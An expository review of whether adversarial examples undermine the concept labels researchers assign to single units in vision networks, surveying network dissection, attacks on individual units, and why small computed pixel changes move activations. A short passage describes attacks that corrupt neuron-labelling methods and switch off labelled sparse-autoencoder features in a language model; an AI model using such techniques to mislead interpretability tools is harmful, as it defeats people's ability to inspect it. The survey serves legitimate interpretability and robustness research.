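# Adversarial examples and the reliability of labels on single neurons

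## Units, the labels put on them, and adversarial examples

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a scene, by passing numbers through layers of small calculating elements called units. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the calculations over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The resulting program works, but its makers cannot understand it just by reading it. One way to study it is to find which inputs raise a single unit's output and name the unit after them. Researchers have named units after objects, textures, grammatical tense and the sentiment of a text. Such a name is a label, a statement of what the unit detects in words a person can understand.

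Adversarial examples put these labels in doubt. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately computed change that affects the network's response but not what a person sees. If such a change can stop an "airplane" unit from responding while the airplane is still plainly visible, the unit may not have been detecting airplanes. The philosopher Freiesleben (2023) warned in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that some tools already explain a network's decisions to users on the assumption that single units represent human concepts. The doubt about labels therefore has some practical importance, because these explanations are wrong if the assumption is wrong.

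### What a unit computes

The arithmetic of one unit is short. The unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function, the nonlinearity:

$$a = g(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s the weights, $b$ the bias, $g$ the nonlinearity, and $a$ the unit's activation for that input. A common choice for $g$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy layer without biases, where the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has an activation of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Another unit, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero. The formula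 doesn't refer to any concept, such as airplanes. Training sets the weights, and a researcher has to infer any meaning afterwards from how the unit behaves.

Networks for images are often convolutional. Instead of computing one sum, a convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image and computes a sum at every position. The output is a grid of numbers, and the filter together with its grid is a channel. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in the grid. In what follows, a unit in a convolutional layer is the whole channel. When researchers need one number per image, they take the highest value in the grid (the peak activation) or the average. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that gives a single number for each input, including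 weighted combinations of neurons.

Activations come in degrees, so saying that a unit "fires" requires a threshold, and no natural value exists. The usual solution is to rank a unit's activations over a large set of images and count only the top few percent as firing. Every unit then fires equally often, whether or not it has a clear preference, because "firing" means only that an activation is high for that unit on that set of images.

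### How network dissection labels a unit

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe network dissection, a method for labelling units. They apply it mainly to VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". The network was trained on 1.8 million photographs, each labelled with its scene but not with the objects in it. It picks the right scene 53.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each of which produces a 14 × 14 grid of activations per photograph.

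Bau and colleagues run the network on photographs not used to train it and collect every unit's grid of activations. They enlarge each grid by interpolation to the size of the photograph. For each unit $u$, they then find the threshold $t_u$ that its activation exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the photographs. They count the unit as firing wherever its activation exceeds $t_u$. A second network, a segmentation model, marks where it finds each of 1,825 concepts in each photograph: objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.

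That gives two sets of positions for every pairing of a unit with a concept, and the score is their overlap, the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P[\,s_c = 1 \ \text{and}\ a_u > t_u\,]}{P[\,s_c = 1 \ \text{or}\ a_u > t_u\,]}$$

In this formula, $a_u$ is the unit's activation at a position, $s_c$ is 1 where the segmentation model detects concept $c$ and 0 elsewhere, and $P$ is the share of positions where the condition in brackets is true. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label. In their summary of the layer, Bau and colleagues leave out units whose best score is under 4%.

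An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why one divides by the union. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on the first three. The label "pet" scores 3/3. "Dog" is too narrow and scores 2/3, while "animal" is too broad and scores 3/6, even though every picture the unit fires on shows an animal.

Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer got the label "airplane", with an overlap of 9.0%. This score is more useful for ranking candidate labels than for judging how well the best one fits, and it is not a hit rate of nine in a hundred. Each unit fires at 1% of positions by construction, so a concept that fills only 0.1% of positions could never score above 10%, even if the unit fired on all of it. The segmentation model used to measure overlap is also imperfect, reaching a mean overlap of only 23.4% on objects itself.

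Bau and colleagues therefore also tested unit 150 as a classifier on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs with 1,000 object classes, including two classes of airplane, "airliner" and "warplane". Calling an image an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeds 23.4 gives a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, so guessing scores 50%. This result is impressive for a unit in a network that never had "airplane" as a class, only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". Still, the average error rate is about one in seven on unaltered photographs.

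*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used an earlier version of the method, with the threshold set at the top 0.5% and images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts. Human raters looked at the image patches that most activated the units in the last convolutional layer of another network, AlexNet. For the units that people could interpret, the raters judged 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the labels written by people.

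Freiesleben finds the 2017 numbers unimpressive. Even the best examples shown overlap by no more than about 30%, the paper gives no justification for the 4% cut-off, and in one network as many as 37 units match "airplane". The 2017 paper reports that moving the cut-off hardly changes how networks rank by interpretability. That is a fair defence of comparing networks, but it doesn't do much to show whether any particular label is right.

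A limit that matters more for adversarial examples is that network dissection picks the best label from a list of human concepts. If what drives a unit is missing from the list, the method still picks another entry, and the list will never include a pattern that people cannot see. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the method works only as well as its underlying data. It also notes that a unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts, in which case the label gives only the top one.

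Plenty of other labelling methods exist. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, compare those for vision networks up to 2024, and Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, bring the list up to date:

- Inspection of top-scoring images: a person looks at the images that activate the unit most and describes what they share.
- Optimised images: a program computes an image that makes the unit fire as strongly as possible, and a person describes the result.
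- Compositional explanations keep the overlap score but allow labels with "and", "or" and "not".
- INVERT builds similar logical labels and scores them by how well the unit's activation separates images with the concept from images without it.
- MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a free description of the image regions that activate the unit.
- FALCON and CLIP-Dissect use CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to match a unit's top images with captions or with a list of words.
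- Describe-and-Dissect captions the top image regions and has a language model condense the captions into a label.
- MAIA hands the job to an AI agent that can select, generate and edit test images.
- LINE has a language model propose a label, generates pictures of it, measures the unit's response and repeats.
- Sparse probing, which works on language models, searches for the one neuron that best predicts a property such as "this text is German".

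### What an adversarial example is

The definition goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Write an image as a list $x$ of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $f(x)$ be the class that the network assigns to it. Choose some other class $l$. The task is to find the smallest change $r$ that makes the network answer $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

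The size of the change, $\|r\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by minimising $c|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r, l)$. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label $l$, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They searched for a value of $c$ at which the network classified the changed image as $l$.

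"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding adversarial examples for every sample tried, on all the networks studied. In one set, AlexNet classified altered pictures of various objects as ostriches. The average distortion across 64 such examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

The word "computed" in the definition matters because random noise of the same size has no comparable effect. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits, so strong that a person could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Computed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

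The formula makes the change small but includes nothing about human eyesight, so a person has to look at the image to confirm that its visible content (what a person would say it shows) stays the same. The target also doesn't have to be the network's final answer. Replacing the condition $f(x+r)=l$ with a condition on one unit, such as requiring unit 150's peak activation to fall below 23.4, turns the problem into an attack on that unit.

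In the same 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues also questioned the meaning of single units, because random weighted combinations of units seemed just as meaningful as the units themselves. They reported this finding and the adversarial examples as two properties of neural networks, and did not derive one from the other.

### The argument in four steps

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) connects adversarial examples to the reliability of labels on single units. It compares the real and the adversarial images that activate a unit most, and concludes that units "do not truly detect semantic objects/parts".

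1. An invisible change to an image can switch a labelled unit on or off.
2. The visible content of the image has not changed.
3. A unit that detects X should follow the presence of X.
4. So the unit does not detect X, and the label misleads.

A photograph of an airliner on a runway might give unit 150, the "airplane" unit, a peak activation well above 23.4. Someone could then compute a small change to the photograph that lowers the peak to 5 but leaves the airliner as visible as before. The third step would then imply that the unit was never an airplane detector.

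Step 1 is an empirical claim supported by experiments. When Bau and colleagues (2020) altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, activations fell in the units labelled for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) traces an attack that makes a network classify a plane as a car, and finds that one neuron becomes inactive and another becomes active. It remains unclear how large and how general such switches are.

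Step 2 is true if "content" means visible content, but not everyone accepts that only visible content counts. Freiesleben, following Ilyas and colleagues (2019), describes patterns that people don't use but that reliably predict a class on ordinary images, such as a texture typical of sweaters. If an invisible change alters such a pattern, it changes something relevant to the image's class, and the unit may be responding to a real difference. This would make the unit's behaviour more reasonable. It's less clear that it would justify the label, which refers to airplanes and not to a hidden pattern that usually comes with them.

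Most of the disagreement is about step 3, particularly how strictly a unit "should follow" the thing it detects. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a demanding example, in which one can say that a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue" if it is high whenever the word occurs, stays close to zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as a better or worse approximation of the unit's behaviour. If step 3 allows no exceptions, unit 150 fails it on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the adversarial examples are unnecessary. If it allows some, anyone making the argument has to explain why exceptions constructed by an attacker should count for more than those that occur naturally.

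Philosophers raise a different difficulty with the same step. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) holds that an internal signal represents something if its function is to detect or refer to that thing, and that correlation alone is not enough. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), paraphrasing criteria by Harding, holds that a pattern of activations represents a thing only if it could also misrepresent it. On this view, an airplane detector can be wrong about an airplane and still be an airplane detector. But one then has to explain what makes a given misfire an error about airplanes rather than a correct response to something else.

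Step 4 is in dispute because researchers draw opposite conclusions from similar observations. Dong and colleagues take the misfiring as evidence that the units respond to patches that help distinguish classes, not to the objects themselves. Bau and colleagues keep the labels and use them to explain the attack, which on their account fools the network by reducing its detection of snow and trees. The step also combines two claims, since a label could be false as a strict statement of what a unit detects and still be a useful guide to its behaviour on ordinary photographs. Some researchers distrust such labels for a reason unrelated to attacks. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and that the field has increasingly turned to other units of analysis.

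## What an attacked image does to hidden units

Researchers can test the first step of the argument, that an invisible change to an image can switch a labelled unit on or off. Most tests attack a network's final answer and then compare the units before and after. Finding changed units this way is less surprising than it looks, because the answer can't change unless some of the units that feed it change too. Attacks aimed at a single unit are rarer but test the step more directly.

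### The bird-head unit

In 2017, Dong and colleagues attacked three networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They computed ten altered versions of each photograph, aimed at the ten classes that the networks rated least likely for it, for a total of 500,000 attacked images. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they balanced the size of the change against the loss, but they added up the losses of all three networks because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool others as well. The networks classified 54.5%, 68.2% and 66.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and each classified less than 0.4% of the attacked images correctly.

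An attacked image could cause a network to misclassify it in two ways. The units might still respond to the right objects while later calculations produce the wrong answer, or the units might stop responding to those objects. To find out which, Dong and colleagues took the 1% of real images (500) and the 1% of attacked images (5,000) that activated each unit most, and looked at what the images in each set had in common.

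Dong and colleagues' main example is unit 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16. The real photographs that activated it most showed birds' heads. The attacked images that activated it most showed assorted objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. Attacked photographs of birds that the network misclassified as something else did not activate it. So the unit followed the network's mistaken answer rather than what the image showed. Dong and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet and ResNet-18.

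### Agreement with the content and with the target

To go beyond hand-picked examples, Dong and colleagues scored units from all the convolutional layers. Let $p$ be the list of shares that each class has among a unit's top real images. Let $q$ be the same list for the true classes of its top attacked images, and $\tilde q$ the list for the classes that the attacker was aiming at. The two scores are

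$$CS_1 = \frac{p^T C q}{\sqrt{p^T C p}\,\sqrt{q^T C q}}, \qquad CS_2 = \frac{p^T C \tilde q}{\sqrt{p^T C p}\,\sqrt{\tilde q^T C \tilde q}}$$

$CS_1$ is high when the attacked images that activate the unit show the same kinds of things as the real images that activate it. $CS_2$ is high when the attacker wanted the network to classify the attacked images as those kinds of things, regardless of what the images show. One would expect unit 147 to have a low $CS_1$ and a high $CS_2$.

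The matrix $C$ gives partial credit for closely related classes and almost none for distant ones. Its entries are $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the number of steps between two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. Identical classes get 1, classes two steps apart get 0.14, and classes four steps apart, such as Persian cat and wolfhound, get 0.0003.

A third score, $p^T C p$, measures how high-level and consistent a unit is. It is the average similarity between the classes of two images drawn at random from the unit's top real images. A bird unit scored 0.17, while a unit for yellow objects scored 0.05 because yellow objects appear in many classes. Five volunteers each compared 2,000 pairs of units by eye and agreed with the score on 84% to 89% of the pairs.

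As this third score rises, $CS_1$ falls and $CS_2$ rises. Units for colours and textures mostly keep responding to what is in the image, while the units that look most like object detectors respond as if the image showed the attacker's target. This is a problem for labels because people find object labels such as "bird head" and "airplane" the most informative.

The experiment's design explains some of this contrast, though. The targets were always the least likely classes, so an attacked bird photograph almost never had another bird as its target. A unit close to the output therefore had to respond to either the content or the target, and the attack had succeeded on nearly every image. High-level units also tend to be in the last convolutional layers, where Bau and colleagues found most of the object units. The trend may therefore reflect a unit's closeness to the output as much as the kind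 of thing it responds to.

In a short 2019 follow-up, Dong and colleagues avoid comparing classes. They apply network dissection to real and attacked versions of images in which people had marked the concepts, and count the units that match a concept. The marked objects are the same in both versions.

| Network | Units matching an object, real images | Attacked images | Units matching a texture, real images | Attacked images |
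|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, more than four fifths of the object matches disappear. But most of the texture matches disappear too, which doesn't fit well with the idea that low-level units are safe. Only AlexNet shows that pattern clearly. Dong and colleagues call a unit "ambiguous" if it fires for unrelated concepts, and count these attacked images as part of the evidence for ambiguity. (They also retrained the networks to resist attacks, which brought some of the matches back.)

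In their 2017 experiment, Dong and colleagues also examined the last convolutional layer as a whole. They took the average distance between an attacked image's activations and those of real images of its true class, and divided it by the average distance among those real images. A ratio of 1 would mean that the attacked image was as close to the real images as they were to one another. The averages were 1.07 for AlexNet, 1.26 for VGG-16 and 1.34 for ResNet-18. They also divided the attacked image's distance from the target class by the usual distance between the two classes, and got 0.80, 0.73 and 0.76 for the same networks. Attacked images had therefore moved towards the target class and away from their own, though only slightly away in AlexNet.

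Attacked images still differed from ordinary members of the target class. Dong and colleagues modelled the typical activations for each class and used this to flag images whose activations were unusual for the class the network had chosen. A randomly chosen attacked image looked more unusual than a randomly chosen real one 82% of the time in AlexNet, 85% in VGG-16 and 93% in ResNet-18. So an object misread as a bird doesn't produce quite the same pattern of activations as a real bird, even if the same unit fires for both.

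### The same effect with the opposite lesson

Bau and colleagues chose an image and looked at which units changed when it was attacked, rather than choosing a unit and looking for images that activate it. In their example, the attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. They picked the four units that mattered most for recognising each class, measured by how much accuracy the network lost when they set a unit's output to zero. The attack reduced the activation of the ski-resort units, such as the one for snow, and increased the activation of the bedroom units at places in the image where the objects in their labels did not exist.

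Bau and colleagues chose these eight units for their importance and measured them on one image, so the result can't show how general the effect is. They therefore repeated the measurement on 1,000 images, attacked towards various wrong classes. On average, peak activations changed most in the units most important to the original class and the target class.

This is the same effect that Dong and colleagues saw in unit 147. Units labelled for the target class activate when the object is absent, and units labelled for the true class become less active even though the object is visible. Dong and colleagues called such units "dummy" detectors, while Bau and colleagues treated them as real detectors that the attack had fooled. Both interpretations predict the same rises and falls in activation, so the measurements can't settle which is right, and the answer depends on what a label is taken to mean.

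Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, tested whether attacks change labelled units more than others. They ran network dissection on ResNet-152 and measured how much an attack changed the region where each unit fires. In most cases, the units that changed most (between 10 and 100 per layer) overlapped significantly more with human concepts than randomly chosen units did, and this difference was more pronounced in deeper layers. Most of the 100 units that changed most were interpretable.

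Two examples from Xu and colleagues show the effect at different depths of the network. When an attack made the network classify a table lamp as a "studio couch", a unit for orange in an early layer responded less, and in the last layer a lamp unit responded less while a sofa unit responded more. When an attack made it classify an airliner as a "seashore", an airplane unit responded less and a beach unit responded more, but an early unit for blue responded to both the original and the attacked image. Xu and colleagues suggest that blue suits both the sky and the sea, so the attack could succeed without changing it.

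Bau and colleagues found that the units that match concepts best also matter to many classes. An attack meant to change the network's answer would naturally work through the units that the answer depends on most, which tend to have good labels. If so, a clear label neither makes a unit fragile nor protects it from attack.

### How many units an attack moves

In many image classifiers, the score of each class is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. An attack that changes the classifier's answer must therefore change some of those activations, and the experiments so far confirm this. The attack could change a few units a lot or many units slightly, and the arithmetic alone doesn't determine which. The difference matters for labels because small shifts that never cross a unit's firing threshold pose little risk to the reliability of its label.

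The effect of an attacked image on hidden units seems to depend on the attack. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) separates sensitive units from the rest. Under attack, the sensitive units start responding to noisy backgrounds and other meaningless regions, while the regions that activate the other units hardly change. Attacks with different targets exploit much the same weaknesses in the early layers but different units in the late layers, which would be expected if late units are more specific to a class.

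Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined an attack designed to disturb a whole layer of VGG-16. It disturbed one of the layer's 512 units strongly and a handful moderately, and left about 83% largely unaffected. Nakka and Alahi optimised images to activate the eight units that changed most, and these images all showed similar circular textures. The attacked images also contained circular patterns, so the attack may have activated these units by adding the patterns they respond to.

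The attack could change each pixel by up to 10 of its 255 brightness steps, and the patterns it added are visible in the published examples. A unit for circular texture that fires at faint circles is responding correctly. This makes the case weaker evidence for the argument, which requires the visible content to stay the same.

Other measurements suggest a broader disturbance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) studies ResNet-18 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. It reports that an attack with many small steps made 2.8 times as many features active in the last stage as clean images did. A cruder one-step attack barely changed the number there (1.02 times) but raised it to about 1.3 times the clean level in earlier layers.

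*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) tracks attacks through the layers of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together. The attack affects few units in the first three layers. In the middle layers, patch activations move further from their values for the unattacked image, and the share of distinct units affected drops again in the last one or two layers.

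In Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, the effect is spread out too. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) detects attacks using features that are more active on attacked images than on clean ones. Reliable detection required at least 128 of the 32,768 features. When the test images came from a different collection, a detector that combined several layers still had precision and recall above 90% in most cases. However, these features were selected because they respond to attacks, so they provide little evidence about how often a feature with an ordinary label misfires.

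### Attacks aimed at one unit

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, asked how far a single unit has to move before the network changes its answer. In the layer just before the class scores, this is easy to calculate. For an image $x$ of class $y$, a rival class $\hat y$ and a unit $i$, the necessary change is

$$\Delta(i,x) = \frac{l_y - l_{\hat y}}{W_{i,\hat y} - W_{i,y}}$$

where $l$ stands for a class's score and $W$ for the weight connecting the unit to a class. Suppose that the true class leads by 3 points, and that each extra point of activation adds 0.5 to the rival's score and subtracts 0.1 from the true one. The lead shrinks by 0.6 per point, so raising the unit by 5 brings the two classes level.

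Suri and Evans then searched for a slightly altered image that makes the network give the same output as it would if this one unit had shifted by $\Delta$. On ImageNet, targeting ResNet-50's most sensitive unit changed the network's answer in 98.1% of cases, with no pixel changing by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. A standard attack on the whole network succeeded in 99.9% of cases. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, targeting one unit of VGG-19 worked only 34.1% of the time, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The success rate rose to 99.9% when they tried 16 units one after another and counted a success if any of them worked.

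However, these numbers describe only the network's answer. Suri and Evans did not report how much the chosen unit's activation changed, and their search could also change all the other units. The result shows that targeting one unit is often enough to find an adversarial example, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker can set a particular unit's activation at will.

Nakka and Alahi trained a separate image-altering network for each of the 512 units in the VGG-16 layer, solely to push that unit's grid of activations as far as possible from its original values. After a short trial, they kept the 40 that worked best against a network other than VGG-16 and trained those fully. Images altered to disturb the top-ranked unit also changed the answers of 16 other convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for the best whole-layer attack. For seven transformers, the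 rates were 25.0% and 18.9%.

Nakka and Alahi take this as a sign that different networks contain similar units. That may be so, but the 40 units were the best of 512, and the budget was again 10 brightness steps. A change made for a unit in one network also seems much less effective on a network with a different design.

The most direct measurement comes from Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They took units in the last layer of ResNet-50 before the class scores and searched, for each unit and image, for the small change that moves that unit's activation the most:

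$$s_i(x,\epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} |h_i(x) - h_i(x+\delta)|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's activation, $\delta$ the change to the image and $\epsilon$ the limit on its size. To make units comparable, they divided the result by the standard deviation of the unit's activation over many clean images, roughly the range it normally covers. They ran the search 100 times per case and kept the best result.

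On average, the units moved by more than ten standard deviations. In any distribution, fewer than 1% of values lie ten or more standard deviations above the average, so an upward shift of that size from an average activation takes a unit past the top-1% threshold that network dissection uses, whatever the unit normally responds to. This is good evidence for step 1, and it doesn't depend on the network's answer changing. Guo and colleagues did not label the units, but the method doesn't favour units that would be hard to label.

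Guo and colleagues also tried the same kind of attack on a monkey. Electrodes recorded from 21 sites in its inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, where many neurons prefer particular things such as faces or hands. Nobody can calculate a biological neuron's response from an image, so they attacked an artificial model of the sites and showed the monkey the altered images. Over six days, they used the recorded responses to improve the model. Because they attacked a model instead of the neurons themselves, the measured effects are a lower limit on how much such an attack could change the neurons' responses.

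The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than ordinary ResNet-50 units, but slightly more sensitive than units in networks trained to resist attacks. At 17 sites, Guo and colleagues altered images from a category that the site responded to least. A change of size 4.0 on average was enough to raise the response to the level of the site's preferred category. For comparison, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. At size 10, the sites fired 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their preferred category, though the images usually still didn't look like that category.

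Human viewers could tell altered from clean images only 51% of the time at size 1, about as good as guessing, but each image appeared for just a tenth of a second, and the changes that reversed a site's preference were larger. A site can also pick up several neurons at once. Even so, the result makes it harder to argue that a unit that can misfire detects nothing, because the same argument would apply to parts of a visual system that recognises objects very well. Guo and colleagues largely accept this consequence, and doubt that "object detector" adequately describes the biological neurons either.

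*Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) describes an attack on the methods that label units. These methods run a network on a set of test images, and the attack makes invisible changes to those images. The changes lower a chosen unit's activation at pixels that show its current concept and raise it at pixels that show another concept. The method then gives the unit a different label, although the network and the visible content of the images are the same. Something similar is possible in language models. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports switching off two labelled features in Gemma2-9B by altering the text.

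### When the answer stays the same

Recent work on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words, shows more clearly that an attacked image can disturb a network's internal activations without changing its answer. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) follows attacked versions of 200 photographs through such a model layer by layer, using a technique that reads the intermediate activations as if they were the final output. The part of the model that produces the words amplifies the corrupted signal for some images and suppresses it for others, and when it suppresses the signal, the model resists the attack.

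Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, attacked particular units without trying to affect the model's answer. In some vision-language models, the same few units occasionally jump to values thousands of times larger than typical for the layer. Ten of the 25 models they tested produced such spikes in response to parts of an image. Ngnawé and colleagues worked out from the weights which direction of input triggers a spike, then altered images to create or remove one. In nine of the ten models, a change of one brightness step per pixel (1/255) was enough.

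In one case, such a change raised the peak activation from 204 to 19,628 times the layer's median, while the model's answer stayed "cheese". Across the models, yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts, although the attack was not designed to preserve them. In these cases, a changed answer cannot explain why the units' activations changed.

The spikes also differ from the misfiring of an "airplane" unit. They usually occur on background regions, in units with no concept label. Ordinary image corruptions often create or move them too, so the instability doesn't depend on an attacker. A closer test of step 1 in these models would apply the same kind of attack to a unit with a well-supported label, without changing the model's answer.

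## How invisible changes can drive a unit

In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a small change to an image moved the average unit by more than ten standard deviations. The arithmetic of a unit explains how this can happen, but not what the unit is responding to. Researchers have given two main answers to that question: patterns that predict a class but that people do not see, and interference between features that a network stores in overlapping directions. These mechanisms can all operate in the same network, but they have different consequences for labels.

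### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to the weighted sum inside a unit. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to an image $x$, the sum becomes

$$w \cdot (x+\eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker gets the largest increase by raising every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. Every change then pushes the sum upwards, and the total increase is $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. More pixels therefore give the attacker a larger effect, even though no single value changes more than before.

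Suppose a toy unit reads a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels directly. With three colour values per pixel, it has 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing one value by a single brightness step, 1/255, changes the unit's weighted sum by only about 0.00004. Raising every value with a positive weight by one step and lowering every value with a negative weight by one step increases the sum by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9, and nobody would notice the difference in the photograph.

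Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half push the sum up and half push it down. Their typical combined effect grows with the square root of the number of changes. That square root is about 388 here, so the sum typically moves by about 388 × 0.01/255, or 0.015. To typically move the sum by 5.9, random noise would have to change each value by 388 brightness steps, more than the whole brightness range.

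Ordinary noise doesn't reveal this weakness because 150,528 random changes practically never line up with the weights. Someone could add faint noise to a million test photographs and see the unit barely react each time. Training on noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues' network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. When they trained it on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack, it still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the type of noise. Training on attacked digits instead reduced the figure to 17.9%.

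Whether 5.9 is a large shift depends on how much the unit's sum normally varies. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum would have a standard deviation of about 1, and the attack would move it by about six standard deviations. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be similar, so the sum's actual standard deviation would depend on how the weights are arranged.

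Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a model that consists of a single unit reading pixels. They trained it to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction given by the signs of the weights, raised the error rate to 99%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. The added pattern doesn't look like a 3, a 7 or the difference between them. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", because the unit responds to whatever best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

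A unit deep inside a network has no direct weights on the pixels, so an attacker uses the gradient instead. The gradient describes how fast the unit's activation would rise with each pixel value, and the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this method to a network's final answer, and a change of about one brightness step per pixel was enough to make the image classifier GoogLeNet misclassify a photograph. The method works if a network responds to small changes roughly as a weighted sum does. This is plausible for ReLU networks because their response consists of straight pieces. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased the change to an image of a digit, the class scores followed straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of change sizes.

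Another test used a network of units that, unlike weighted sums, respond strongly only near one stored pattern. This network still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the ordinary network. This supports the idea that units respond so strongly to attacked images because they compute weighted sums.

Real convolutional units are more complex than the toy unit. A filter in the first layer of VGG-16 reads only 27 values at each position. With the toy unit's weights, a change of one brightness step could move the filter's sum by only about 0.001, so large effects have to build up over several layers. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) measured how far a small change to an image could move a layer's activations, relative to the usual distance between two images. The first few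 layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as stable as those of a network trained to resist attacks, but the later layers were not. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that units for colours and textures are steadier under attack than units for objects.

The response of a real network is also less linear than the toy calculation assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version did not lie in the same linear region, a set of images for which the network acts as one fixed weighted sum. The network's response was also significantly less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. So the gradient at the original image isn't enough to calculate the effect of an attack on a real unit. Small changes can still add up because the response is a weighted sum within each region and the attacker can recalculate the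 gradient after every small step.

### Patterns that people do not see

The summation argument takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training would produce a unit that responds to a pattern that looks like noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that the pattern is often useful for predicting the class. Training rewards a classifier for correct answers, whatever they are based on, so it doesn't reward using a tail or a pair of ears more than using any other pattern that predicts the class equally well.

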